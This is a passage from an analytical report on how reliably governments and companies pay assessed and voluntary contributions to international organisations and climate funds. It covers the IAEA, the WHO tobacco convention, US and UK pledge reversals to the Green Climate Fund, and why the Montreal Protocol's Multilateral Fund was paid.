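In most years, companies eventually paid about 97% of what WHO billed them for pandemic influenza, although none had a legal duty to pay. This casts some doubt on the common belief that treaty funding becomes predictable once it is assessed. The parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control acted on that belief in November 2016, when they dropped the word "voluntary" from the name of their dues "in a bid for more predictable funding", according to a statement in Tobacco Reporter's *Internal dissent at CoP meeting* (2016).

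"Assessed" usually implies a legal duty to pay, a published share for each payer, and a penalty for not paying, such as loss of a vote. A fund may have only some of these. The IAEA publishes each member's share of its Technical Cooperation Fund, but members have no legal duty to pay it and cannot lose their vote for not paying. Under the Mine Ban Convention, the costs of meetings "shall be borne" by the participating states according to an adjusted UN scale, so there is both a duty and a share. Even so, UNODA told the parties in 2022 that 57 of them had not met this obligation, and that 28 had owed money for two years or more.

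### Three kinds of money at the IAEA

The IAEA is useful for comparing these arrangements because much the same governments pay for all of them. Its regular budget is assessed, and a member that owes two years' dues can lose its vote. Members have published shares of the Technical Cooperation Fund but no duty to pay them. Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary and have no set shares.

The IAEA collected 97% of its assessed contributions for 2024 within the year, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Its voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund received 95% of its target. The gap was only two percentage points, so the legal duty to pay and the threat of losing a vote seem to have made very little difference that year. Including debts from earlier years, members owed the regular budget €48.8 million at the end of 2024, or 11.5% of a year's assessment.

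The larger difference is between the Technical Cooperation Fund and other voluntary contributions. Payments to the fund barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but the agency's total voluntary cash income fell by 11%, from €280.3 million to €248.4 million. Donors gave €23.2 million less for assistance to Ukraine and €10.6 million less for the Rays of Hope cancer programme, but €6.9 million more for Atoms4Food, an initiative on food and farming. A donor that gives in an emergency and then stops has not broken a promise, but an agency cannot hire permanent staff on such income.

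Canada's spending records suggest why the fund works so much like an assessed budget. As noted earlier, Canadian officials treat their "voluntary assessed contribution" to the fund as a financial obligation. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to Vienna Convention* uses stronger language for dues to that convention, the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol, calling them "a legally binding obligation of membership and a non-discretionary expenditure". Yet officials scheduled both the binding payment of C$30,000 and the voluntary one of C$3.93 million for completion by 1 January 2026.

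The labels "assessed" and "voluntary" could still matter when money is short. Canada's record for the Technical Cooperation Fund cites the purpose of its development aid programme, which ministers can cut. Ministers would find it harder to cut an expense that their officials call non-discretionary.

### The tobacco convention's change of label

The tobacco convention allows a before-and-after test because the parties changed the label on their dues but kept the same kind of scale for setting them. They called the dues "voluntary assessed contributions" through 2016–2017 and "assessed contributions" from 2018–2019 onwards. The table shows the share of each period's dues still unpaid on two dates. The 2023 balances come from the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Payment of Assessed Contributions and measures to reduce Parties in arrears* (2023), and the later ones from its 2025 report of the same title.

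| Period | Label when set | Dues ($m) | Unpaid, 30 April 2023 | Unpaid, 30 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Voluntary assessed | 9.10 | 1.05% | 1.04% |
| 2016–2017 | Voluntary assessed | 9.10 | 1.25% | 1.23% |
| 2018–2019 | Assessed | 8.80 | 2.00% | 1.37% |
| 2020–2021 | Assessed | 8.80 | 5.42% | 2.18% |
| 2022–2023 | Assessed | 8.80 | 31.63% | 5.07% |
| 2024–2025 | Assessed | 8.80 | – | 40.49% |

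Parties have had longer to pay the voluntary dues in the table than the assessed ones. This makes assessed dues look less reliably paid in either column, so the fair comparison is between debts of the same age. In April 2023, five years and four months after the end of 2017, parties still owed 1.25% of the last dues set as voluntary. In April 2025, the same length of time after the end of 2019, they owed 1.37% of the first dues set as assessed.

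The difference is about $10,600, less than Ukraine alone owed for 2018–2019. Venezuela owed more than half of the unpaid money in both cases. Without Venezuela, the unpaid share rises from 0.46% to 0.65%. The number of parties with a balance outstanding at that age also rose, from 26 to 37, though most of the additional debtors owed very small sums and the pandemic may have delayed some of their payments.

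The comparison is imperfect because the parties changed the label less than a year into the 2016–2017 period, so the secretariat collected much of that period's "voluntary" money under the new name. Both sets of balances also date from after the change, and the change may have prompted some governments to clear old debts. It could therefore have improved payment for all periods at once without this comparison revealing it. Still, in these figures, dues set as assessed were paid no more reliably than dues set just before the change.

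There was also little room for improvement, because as of April 2025 the largest national contributors (Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) owed nothing for any completed period. Unusually, the United States never joined the convention, so the budget does not depend on the country whose unpaid contributions do the most damage elsewhere.

### When a debtor loses its vote

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly if it owes at least as much as its total dues for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the country's control. A country can therefore owe nearly two years of dues and still vote. For example, if its dues are $100 million a year and it already owes $199 million, it can keep its vote indefinitely by paying $100 million every year, without ever clearing the debt.

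The rule has been hard to apply to powerful countries. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the limit by refusing to pay for peacekeeping, and the Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding most of its session without formal votes. The threat can still have some effect. In 1999 the United States paid enough to keep its vote, though it still owed a great deal. At the end of 2025, members were $1.57 billion behind on payments to the UN's regular budget, about two-fifths of that year's total, and the United States owed most of it. Members have a legal duty to pay into the regular budget, with a published scale and a penalty, yet it is in worse financial trouble than the IAEA's voluntary fund.

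Parties to the tobacco convention have been reluctant to punish debtors. In 2016 they agreed on possible measures against those that owed two years' dues, including suspension of the right to vote. In 2018 they barred debtors without a repayment plan from holding office at the conference, but postponed the loss of votes until the end of the next conference. In 2021 they applied neither measure because of the pandemic. The secretariat noted in 2023 that the measures had "never been fully applied".

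By April 2025, after another round of warnings, 11 debtors had paid up, but 23 other parties had fallen into arrears, raising the total from 59 to 71. None submitted a repayment plan. That November the conference again barred such debtors from office and suspended the votes of those subject to that penalty, according to WHO FCTC's *Contribuições Obrigatórias* (2025). It is too early to know whether these penalties will work. The conference usually decides by consensus, so losing its vote may matter little to a government.

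Other treaties have had similar trouble. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas can suspend members' votes, but seven members owed two or more years of contributions (ICCAT, 2016). The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a milder penalty. A party four or more years in arrears has to keep to a payment plan before its representatives are considered for funding to attend meetings, according to the convention's *Important information for Parties in Arrears*. This gives poor countries a practical reason to pay, but they usually owe the least, and rich countries pay for their own delegates' travel anyway.

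### Why the figures look so bad in May

By 15 May 2026, the UN climate secretariat had not received €24.3 million (59%) of its €41.1 million in dues for the year, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026). The United States and China owed two-thirds of the unpaid amount. The secretariat calls each party's share "indicative", but payment is due on 1 January and it records unpaid amounts as arrears.

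Much of this money is probably late and will still arrive. Many governments' budget years do not begin in January. Japan's begins in April and the United States' in October. Some large contributors also usually pay near the end of a period. In April 2023, China had paid none of its tobacco dues for 2022–2023 and accounted for almost half of the unpaid balance. Two years later, it owed nothing for that period.

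By 15 May 2014, parties had paid the climate secretariat 29.5% of that year's dues for the Kyoto Protocol, according to UNFCCC (2014). Later that year the figure was 68%, as IISD reported. The May figure overstated default, since more than half of the money outstanding then had arrived by the later date. About a third of the dues was still unpaid, however, so lateness did not explain the whole shortfall.

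Debts from earlier years are a better measure of default. The climate secretariat was owed €15.8 million from earlier years in May 2026, which is less than 40% of one year's dues but includes debts going back to 1996. The United States owed €7 million of this for 2025. It had also paid nothing for 2026, so its debt looks less like lateness than China's does. If every other party eventually paid in full and the United States did not, the secretariat would lose about a fifth of its 2026 dues.

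The ozone treaties' secretariat shows the same pattern. Its funds pay for meetings and staff and are separate from the Multilateral Fund. At the end of April 2026, parties had yet to pay 68% of that year's dues to the Montreal Protocol's trust fund, according to UNEP's *Indicative financial report for the year 2026 as at 30 April 2026* (2026). Unpaid dues from all earlier years came to only 29% of one year's dues, and the United States owed 44% of that debt.

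Late payments still cause problems, but the ozone funds can keep operating because they hold large cash balances. The Montreal Protocol's trust fund had $4.8 million in cash, most of a year's budget, while contributions were outstanding.

### Which element predicts payment

The next table compares the funds for which a payment rate is available. It adds the FAO's treaty on plant genetic resources, which asks its parties for voluntary contributions on an indicative scale. Around 2015, about 80% of that money arrived by the end of each two-year budget, according to FAO (2015).

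| Money | Legal duty | Published share or individual bill | Possible loss of vote | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA regular budget, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97% within the year |
| IAEA Technical Cooperation Fund, 2024 | No | Yes | No | 95% |
| Tobacco convention, 2022–2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but long deferred | 95% after a further 16 months |
| Companies' influenza payments, 2021 | No | Yes | No | 55% within the year, 97% by mid-2023 |
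| Plant genetic resources treaty, about 2015 | No | Yes | No | About 80% by the end of the period |

These funds counted their money at different dates, so small gaps between their payment rates mean little. But payers with no legal duty to pay reached about 95% in two very different systems, one of governments and one of companies. In both systems, as in the assessed budgets, every payer receives a specific figure at regular intervals. An official can put that figure in next year's budget without deciding again how much to give, and everyone else can work out who has not paid. Of the three elements, the individual share appears to be the best predictor of payment.

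Assigning each payer a share does not by itself ensure payment. The plant treaty has shares too, and did noticeably worse than WHO or the IAEA. UNEP's core fund also publishes shares, but fewer than half of its members had contributed by the end of 2023. Payers may treat a share as a bill only when they value what the organisation does or worry about their standing in it. Companies need WHO's influenza laboratories, and IAEA members meet every year in a forum where recipients care a great deal about technical cooperation.

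Who the largest payers are matters at least as much as the rules. When one government owes a fifth of a budget, whether it pays matters more than whether a hundred small members do. Most of the Multilateral Fund's early arrears also came from a small group of countries, those of the collapsing Soviet bloc.

A legal duty to pay probably helps a little, particularly when a finance ministry is looking for cuts. The effect is hard to measure because governments tend to accept such a duty for modest sums they already expect to pay. Reliable payment of those sums does not show that governments would pay a much larger sum if the promise were binding.

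### A full share of a smaller total

Assessment does not stop governments from agreeing on too small a budget. When the parties to the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) dropped "voluntary" from the name of their contributions, they also insisted on zero nominal growth, according to the Council of the EU. The total for the next period fell by 3%. The total has been $8,801,093 for every two-year period since 2020–2021, and the WHO FCTC's draft budget decision for 2026–2027 has the same figure. The Council of the EU (2021) recorded a warning from the secretariat that year that the parties would soon have to consider whether zero nominal growth was still feasible.

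When the assessed budget is small, the rest of the work depends on what donors choose to fund. The Framework Convention Alliance, a campaign group, welcomed the use of assessed money for the secretariat's staff in *Proposed workplan and budget for the financial period 2022-2023* (2021), but was concerned that money for carrying out the treaty came mainly from extrabudgetary contributions.

Voluntary contributions can be selective, as those to the climate secretariat show. In the first four and a half months of 2026, the secretariat received $23.9 million in voluntary money for supplementary activities, 76% of it from two foundations, Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Wellcome Trust. Over the same period, its fund for helping delegates attend the negotiations received about $52,000, all from Australia.

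Total voluntary contributions can rise faster than assessed ones, but they can also fall quickly. Donors pledged $5.3 billion to the Global Environment Facility (GEF) for 2022–2026, up from $4.1 billion for the previous four years. According to the GEF, pledges for the next period had passed $4.5 billion by November 2026. If no more follow, the total will fall by about 15%. Donors choose their amounts before formally committing to them, so the fund can shrink even if every donor meets its commitment.

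This decline is part of a wider one. The OECD's *Multilateral Development Finance 2026* (2026) reports that major donors cut their contributions to multilateral development organisations by more than 15% in 2024, and projects that contributions could fall by 23–30% by 2027. These figures combine core and earmarked money, so they do not show whether assessed contributions held up better than voluntary ones. They are consistent with the IAEA's experience in 2024, when assessed income rose by 2% while voluntary income fell.

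Assessed budgets usually lose value more slowly, through inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 28% between 2018 and 2025, so the tobacco convention's $8.8 million now buys what about $6.9 million bought in 2018. That $1.9 million loss is more than four times what parties still owed in April 2025 for 2022–2023.

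## How donor governments reverse their promises

A new government can cancel a contribution within days of taking office, much faster than inflation reduces its value. After a minister pledges money at a conference, the promise can still fail when officials at home draw up the budget, when the legislature votes on it, or when the treasury has to pay, often over several years and more than one government.

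| Route | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No budget request | President or cabinet | Trump requested nothing for the Global Environment Facility for 2026 |
| No appropriation | Legislature | Congress refused Obama's request for the Green Climate Fund for 2016 |
| Conditions | Legislature | A House bill for 2017 would have barred payments to the same fund |
| Rescission | Legislature, usually at the executive's request | Congress cancelled $7.9 billion of foreign affairs money in 2025 |
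| Withdrawal | Executive | The United States left the Green Climate Fund in January 2026 |
| Relabelling | Aid ministry | Britain counted more of its existing aid as climate finance |

A rescission is a law that cancels money the legislature has approved but the government has not yet spent. With relabelling, the government keeps paying but counts existing aid towards the new promise.

Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only money that Congress has appropriated, and each Congress can repeal what an earlier one passed. A president's pledge is therefore little more than a statement of what he will ask Congress for. In a parliamentary system, the government usually controls the majority, which makes its pledges safer while it is in office, but the next government can drop them. The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026)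 lists the latest pledges from Canada, Denmark, Finland and Norway as "subject to parliamentary approval".

### American pledges to the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund gives grants and cheap loans for climate projects in developing countries. The World Resources Institute's *Fact-Checking Trump on Climate Finance* points out that contributions are voluntary, and the Paris Agreement does not require any country to pay the fund a particular amount.

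In November 2014 President Obama pledged $3 billion over four years. Congress refused the money his administration requested for the 2016 financial year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 125*, so the State Department used the Economic Support Fund, which a 1961 law lets the president spend on terms he chooses, to promote economic or political stability abroad. The department paid $500 million in March 2016 and another $500 million on 17 January 2017, three days before Donald Trump took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Paris Agreement* (2017) notes that both payments used money from the 2016 financial year. That year had ended in September 2016, so Obama could make the second payment only because the account's money stayed available for longer than a year.

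Griffith (2017), a Republican congressman, objected that Congress had never authorised or appropriated money for the fund and that the payments went against Congress's intent. The payments were probably legal because the 1961 law is broad, but Griffith was right that Congress had turned down a specific request. For 2017, a House bill would have barred contributions to the fund, but the Senate's version reserved $500 million for it.

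Because no law required the payments, Trump could stop them without asking Congress. He requested nothing for the fund in his first full budget proposal, and the United States did not pay the remaining $2 billion during the rest of his term.

President Biden paid the fund from the same account as Obama. In April 2023 his administration announced a payment of $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Climate Finance* (2023). It also requested $1.6 billion for 2024, but that year's spending law listed no money for the fund. In December 2023 the administration pledged another $3 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Climate Finance* (2024), it then asked Congress to provide this as mandatory spending over four years, which would not have needed a new vote each year. Congress did not agree.

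*Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports that a week after Trump returned to office, Secretary of State Marco Rubio informed the UN that the United States "rescinds any outstanding pledges" to the fund. Congress did not have to vote on this because it had never set the money aside.

| Date | Event | Pledged ($bn) | Paid ($bn) | Still outstanding ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
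| November 2014 | Obama's pledge | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
| March 2016 | First payment | – | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| January 2017 | Second payment | – | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2017–2021 | Trump stops payments | – | 0 | 2.0 |
| April 2023 | Biden's payment | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | Biden's pledge | 3.0 | – | 4.0 |
| January 2025 | Trump cancels $4.0 billion | – | – | 0 |
| Total | | 6.0 | 2.0 | |

The United States paid a third of what two presidents had pledged, but the fund's current list shows $2 billion pledged and $2 billion paid. Pledges from the fund's first round totaled about $10.3 billion in 2017 and total $9.3 billion on the current list, evidently because the fund has removed the $1 billion that Trump cancelled. Dividing payments by pledges using today's list would therefore miss the largest default in the fund's history.

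### Which bodies the United States left

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations. A memorandum of 7 January 2026 then told government departments to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). For UN bodies, it defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". The next day the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced that the United States was withdrawing from the Green Climate Fund and giving up its seat on the fund's board (*Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund*, 2026).

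| Body or fund | American action |
|---|---|
| UN climate convention | On the January 2026 list |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | On the list |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | On the list |
| Green Climate Fund | Pledges cancelled in January 2025; left in January 2026 |
| Loss and damage fund | Left the board in 2025 |
| WHO | Not on the list; Trump had ordered withdrawal separately in January 2025 |
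| IAEA | Not on the list |
| Montreal Protocol and its Multilateral Fund | Not on the list |
| Global Environment Facility | Not on the list |

Governments set up the centre in Ukraine in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. The loss and damage fund helps countries that climate change has already harmed. The United States had helped to create it at the 2023 climate conference, according to JURIST's *US withdraws from board of UN climate damage fund*. Companies make the influenza payments, so leaving WHO does not directly stop them.

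Bodies that are not on the list can still lose their funding. The United States had been giving the Global Environment Facility about $150 million a year, but Trump requested nothing for it for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). He also asked Congress for an 81% cut to the account that pays dues to more than 40 organisations. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) reported that in 2025 he proposed taking back $437 million that Congress had approved for international organisations, including money for the Montreal Protocol.

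Congress protected some of this spending. Its foreign aid law for 2026 provides about $50 billion, 16% less than the year before but nearly $20 billion more than Trump wanted (Saldinger 2026, *US lawmakers strike 50B foreign assistance deal surpassing Trumps plan*). The law kept the Global Environment Facility's funding level (Climate Leadership Council, *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*) but cut or ended funding for several development banks.

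Money may go unpaid even after a legislature has appropriated it. The Rescissions Act of July 2025 cancelled $7.9 billion that Congress had approved for foreign affairs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025). The following month Trump proposed cancelling another $4.9 billion so close to the end of the financial year that the money expired before Congress had to vote.

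### Britain and other European donors

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government pledged £1.62 billion to the Green Climate Fund for 2024–2027. On 12 May 2026 the Labour government told the fund it would pay only £815 million, according to the fund's *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026). At the fund's exchange rate the cut is worth about $1 billion, a tenth of what donors had confirmed for the period.

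This cut was smaller than the American one but disrupted the fund's plans more. Britain had signed a contribution agreement for the full amount, and the fund had budgeted for it. The United States had signed no such agreement for the $4 billion it cancelled, so the fund had not counted on that money, as NRDC explains. The GCF Observer Network's *Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026), a statement by civil society groups that follow the board, describes Britain's action as unprecedented in the fund's history and adds that no fund policy covers such a case. The fund responded by preparing an amendment to the agreement.

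Britain decided in 2025 to reduce its aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027/28 so it could spend more on defence. *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* (Gabbatiss, 2026) reports that the fund's director told the board the cut to Britain's contribution came as the country reduced aid to "invest more in addressing growing security threats".

Britain plans to spend about £6 billion in total on climate finance over three years, after promising £11.6 billion over the previous five. That is a fall from £2.3 billion to £2 billion a year, or 14%. Gabbatiss puts the fall at roughly half after allowing for inflation and changes in accounting.

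The accounting matters because Britain had met part of its £11.6 billion promise by widening its definition of climate finance midway through the period. The official aid watchdog estimated that this change would supply £1.724 billion, or 15% of the total. The Center for Global Development notes that overall aid was about £25 billion lower than expected, and finds it remarkable that the government kept the promise at all. But much of the cost fell on the parts of the aid budget that ministers had not protected. Save the Children asks what incentive a government has to protect its payments to the Green Climate Fund if it can meet its headline promise without them.

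Germany cut its core contributions to multilateral organisations by more than half in 2024, a reduction of $8.2 billion, according to Tamonan (2026), *What did donors spend on multilateral aid in 2024?*. The German government was under pressure to stay within constitutional limits on borrowing. A single year's figure can mislead because large contributions often arrive unevenly, and Germany agreed to pay the Green Climate Fund €500 million early in 2026. France cut more than €2 billion from its 2025 aid budget to reduce its deficit. The Dutch government announced a cut of €2.4 billion a year from 2027 and said that aid should do more to serve Dutch interests.

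Total aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record. NRDC attributes 70% of the fall to the United States.

### The donors' case

*GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee 2026), written for Third World Network, a group sympathetic to developing countries, describes the case donor governments made at the Green Climate Fund's board meeting in mid-2026. France's representative complained that two-thirds of the fund's resources came from five countries and said he had to justify further payments to taxpayers. Japan cited tight budgets. Switzerland's representative said she would have to prove at home that the fund was delivering results and had an efficient board. Germany's representative warned that blaming the few remaining donors would be a hard message to take back to parliament.

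Saudi Arabia's representative replied that the previous replenishment began in 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and during the recovery from the pandemic, yet nobody had cited those crises as a reason to expect less. The point about consistency is fair, but governments' debts and defence plans have grown since.

Fiscal pressure explains the British cut better than the American one. Britain's reduction in total aid was large enough to pay for much of its planned rise in defence spending, and once ministers had capped the total, every large pledge was at risk. American climate finance under Obama was about $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the spending that Congress votes on annually, so cancelling it could hardly affect the deficit.

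Trump's stated objections were mostly about the purpose of the spending. In 2017 he said that the Green Climate Fund would "redistribute wealth out of the United States", and in 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its goals conflicted with affordable, reliable energy. The fund answered that supporting such energy was central to its work (Green Climate Fund 2026). Trump had also promised voters that he would stop paying for UN climate programmes, which he could not do without breaking Obama's promise. If every president could commit his successors to spending money, voters would have less control over spending.

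Doubts about the Green Climate Fund's results have some basis. By the end of April 2026 the fund had disbursed $6.6 billion, a third of the $20.2 billion it had committed to projects. Some delay is normal because climate projects take years to build. But the GCF Observer Network blames many of the delays on unrealistic promises of private investment. If that is right, it weakens the case of donors who want the fund to rely more on private money.

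### What limited the damage

The Green Climate Fund approves projects only against cash and promissory notes it already holds. When the United States left, the fund could therefore say that it had enough money for every project it had approved. The withdrawal reduced the money available for projects that had not yet reached the board.

At the end of March 2026 the Green Climate Fund held $12.1 billion in cash and $5.3 billion in notes. The notes commit a donor more firmly than a pledge does. By the end of July Britain had delivered £655 million in cash and notes, which is less than its reduced contribution of £815 million, so the cut affected only money it had not yet handed over. Notes are still worth somewhat less than cash because the fund has to wait for payment. The fund's *2025 Financial Statements* (2026) account for that wait by recording $24 million of interest income on unpaid notes.

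Laws that cover several years have given weaker protection. A 2015 British law set a target for aid of 0.7% of national income, but a government that misses it only has to explain itself to Parliament. Successive governments have planned for 0.5% and then 0.3%. In the United States, money that stays available for more than a year helped Obama make a last payment, but it would not have helped him commit Trump to further payments.

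Domestic businesses can protect a promise better. The US Chamber of Commerce supported American ratification of the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment, and Schonhardt quotes a former Senate aide who called the Multilateral Fund "critical to creating markets in developing countries for U.S. products". When a country such as India replaces harmful refrigerants, it often buys American equipment. This may help explain why the Protocol was not on Trump's list. Business interests are less united behind the Green Climate Fund. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2017 that cutting climate finance could help sustain markets for fossil fuels and related technologies, including American exports.

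The fund has also found money without asking donors. NRDC reports that the fund's board agreed to hold less capital in reserve against failed loans and guarantees, which should free up $4.3 billion over two years. That is more than four times the British cut, but it leaves less money to cover losses if projects fail. *Putting pledges into practice* (Chhetri and Patel, 2025) reports that developing countries also worry that such reforms could lead to higher interest rates and shorter loans.

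### Replacing a large payer

If a payer with share *s* leaves and the others want to keep the total unchanged, each of them must multiply its contribution by:

1 / (1 − *s*)

If a donor with a 25% share leaves and the target stays the same, everyone else has to pay a third more (1/0.75 = 1.33). The United States had a 25% share of the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund in 2024. If it had left and the target had stayed at €96 million, Belgium's share would have risen from €764,160 to €1,018,880. If donors responsible for only half of the remaining money had agreed to fill the gap, those donors would have had to pay two-thirds more.

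Other donors have come close to making up for a missing American pledge once. The United States originally pledged about 29% of the $10.3 billion total in the Green Climate Fund's 2014 round, and it pledged nothing in the 2019 round. The other donors would have had to raise their pledges by 41% to match the 2014 total. They raised them by about 35%, to $9.9 billion, and Germany, Britain and Sweden each doubled theirs in their own currencies. Some might have given more anyway, so the American absence may not explain the whole increase.

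China, an obvious candidate to replace American money, has so far replaced less of it than its growing share of UN budgets suggests. Its share of the UN's regular budget rose from about 15% to 20% in 2025 because the formula that sets members' shares reflects its economic growth. The United States still owes 22%, so China's increase reduced other countries' shares and did not fill the gap left by American non-payment. China has not contributed to the Green Climate Fund in any round.

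Foundations can help with small budgets, but none could easily replace $4 billion. In January 2025 Bloomberg Philanthropies offered to help cover the American share of the climate secretariat's budget. In early 2026 it and the Wellcome Trust gave the secretariat about $18 million, roughly twice a year's American dues, but the money was for supplementary activities and did not settle those dues.

Some shortages began before the American withdrawals. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate change, raised $135 million at the November 2025 climate conference against a target of $300 million. Chhetri and Patel note that the fund has missed this target every year since 2022.

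Donors confirmed $10.0 billion for the Green Climate Fund's 2023 round, but Britain's cut will reduce this to about $9.0 billion, less than the 2019 round even before adjusting for inflation. Britain will contribute 43% less than it did in 2019, when it helped make up for the missing American money.

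## Why the Multilateral Fund delivered

For more than thirty years, through many changes of government, donors have paid most of what they owed the Multilateral Fund. The Fund has given $4.5 billion in grants to 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries, according to its publication *Pioneering environmental change*.

Scholars often explain different parts of this record. Some explain why donors paid, others why developing countries joined the treaty or why their factories phased out the chemicals. The threat of a trade ban, for example, might explain why a country joined, but not why Germany paid its share.

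Early assessments of the fund were cautious. In the title of a 1996 study, DeSombre and Kauffman called it a "partial success story". The study appeared in a book on whether environmental aid increased governments' concern, helped them reach agreements and built their capacity to act (National Humanities Center, *Institutions for Environmental Aid*). In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) could not yet tell whether the large developing countries would stop using CFCs, because their first limits had taken effect only in July 1999. Those countries have since ended almost all CFC use, and the remaining dispute is about why.

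### What donors gained

The United States had unusually strong reasons to want the treaty. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American policy followed from a comparison of domestic costs and benefits. He reproduces estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in 1985 dollars.

| Scenario | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States makes the cuts | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
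| All parties make the cuts | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |

The benefits were mainly fewer skin cancers and cataracts. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called a similar study by the president's economic advisers a "major break" in the argument within the administration. The Senate ratified the treaty unanimously, as Benedick (2005) recalled in testimony.

On these figures, other countries' participation was worth $2.2 trillion to the United States, about 9,000 times the fund's first three-year budget. This ratio overstates the fund's value, because much of the gain came from cuts by Europe and Japan, which needed no payment. But the EPA's projections show why developing countries mattered. The ozone layer would shrink by 49% by 2100 if the United States acted alone, 50% if nobody acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

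Even so, in May 1990 the United States refused to support the fund. Meadows (1990) called this ungenerous when generosity would be "inexpensive, easy, and even to our own benefit". According to DeSombre, American officials feared setting a precedent of paying for every later environmental treaty. The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking* blames White House staff and budget officials, who had prevailed over the experts at the EPA and the State Department. The large national benefit made the payment easy to justify, but it took intense lobbying by allies to change the government's mind in June.

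Chemical companies gave governments another reason to support the treaty. American producers had faced a ban on most CFC spray cans since 1978 and expected stricter rules at home. They wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits and hoped to sell substitutes abroad. Britain resisted strict controls while its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, opposed them, and supported a phase-out after the company saw a market for substitutes. The scientific evidence had also become much stronger by then, so the company's change of position was probably only part of the reason for Britain's.

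The fund adds to these commercial gains because, as DeSombre notes, much of its money buys equipment, chemicals or expertise from companies in donor countries.

### What brought China and India in

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers trade limits the Montreal Protocol's main incentive for joining and complying. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with non-members. The threat to cut off trade was credible because doing so would help members by preventing CFC production from moving to non-members. Barrett wrote that members had never needed to impose the ban. He treats the fund as an additional, positive incentive for developing countries.

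DeSombre gives the fund more weight. A country that imported all its CFCs had to join to be sure of its supply, but China and India could make their own and might have formed a separate trading bloc. The 1987 treaty already included the trade limits, yet Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users among developing countries that had joined by the time of the London negotiations. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also credits the negotiations that produced the fund and the technology transfer rules.

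The dates favour DeSombre but don't settle the matter. The ban on importing CFCs from non-members began only in January 1990, and the ban on exporting to them in 1993. China and India joined in 1991 and 1992, so the threat was becoming real as the money became available. The two incentives probably strengthened each other. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* points out that the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined. If the money brought in the large producers, it also strengthened the trade threat against countries that stayed out.

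Shared control made the offer more attractive. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund* calls the equal voting power of developing countries an "almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". DeSombre argues that the double majority convinced each side that the other could not run the fund alone. Donors also had reason to trust the fund. At its third meeting, the Executive Committee rejected all the implementing agencies' work programmes as confusing and overlapping.

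The recipients' strongest leverage was the damage they could do by staying out. One forecast was that China and India would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding global public goods*, use a bargaining model to show that such leverage can also be expensive for donors. Suppose a project costs 3 and is worth 4 to each of three donors. A donor bargaining alone would pay at most 4, but the three together would pay up to 12, and a recipient that knows this can hold out for more. Donors may therefore prefer not to pool their money.

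Some recipients did try to use this leverage. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. In 1999 Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out until more funding was available. The Executive Committee stopped paying for conversions like China's, and its caps and cut-off dates limited what other recipients could demand. The word "agreed" in "all agreed incremental costs" thus protected donors, which may be one reason they kept paying.

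### The five cases compared

The table summarises the five promises and how far each was delivered.

| | Nuclear assistance | Multilateral Fund | $100 billion goal | Soviet weapons aid | Influenza payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Binding but vague | Binding and fairly precise | Exact sum, loose definition, weak legal force | Project ceilings, subject to votes in Congress | Exact formula, not binding on companies |
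| Institution | IAEA | Own fund, with equal votes for donors and recipients | None for the goal as a whole | US Defense Department | WHO |
| Contribution | Voluntary, with published shares | Assessed | Voluntary, without shares | Single donor | Individual bills without a legal duty |
| Yearly bill | €98m (2025) | About $160m (2021–2023) | $100bn | $300m–$400m | $28m |
| Donors' own gain | Support for the NPT | Fewer skin cancers; sales of substitutes | Less warming, shared by all countries; some exports | Fewer missiles that could reach the United States | Virus strains for vaccines |
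| Recipients' leverage | Little after joining | Could stay out and make CFCs | Could do less about emissions | Held warheads | Could withhold viruses |
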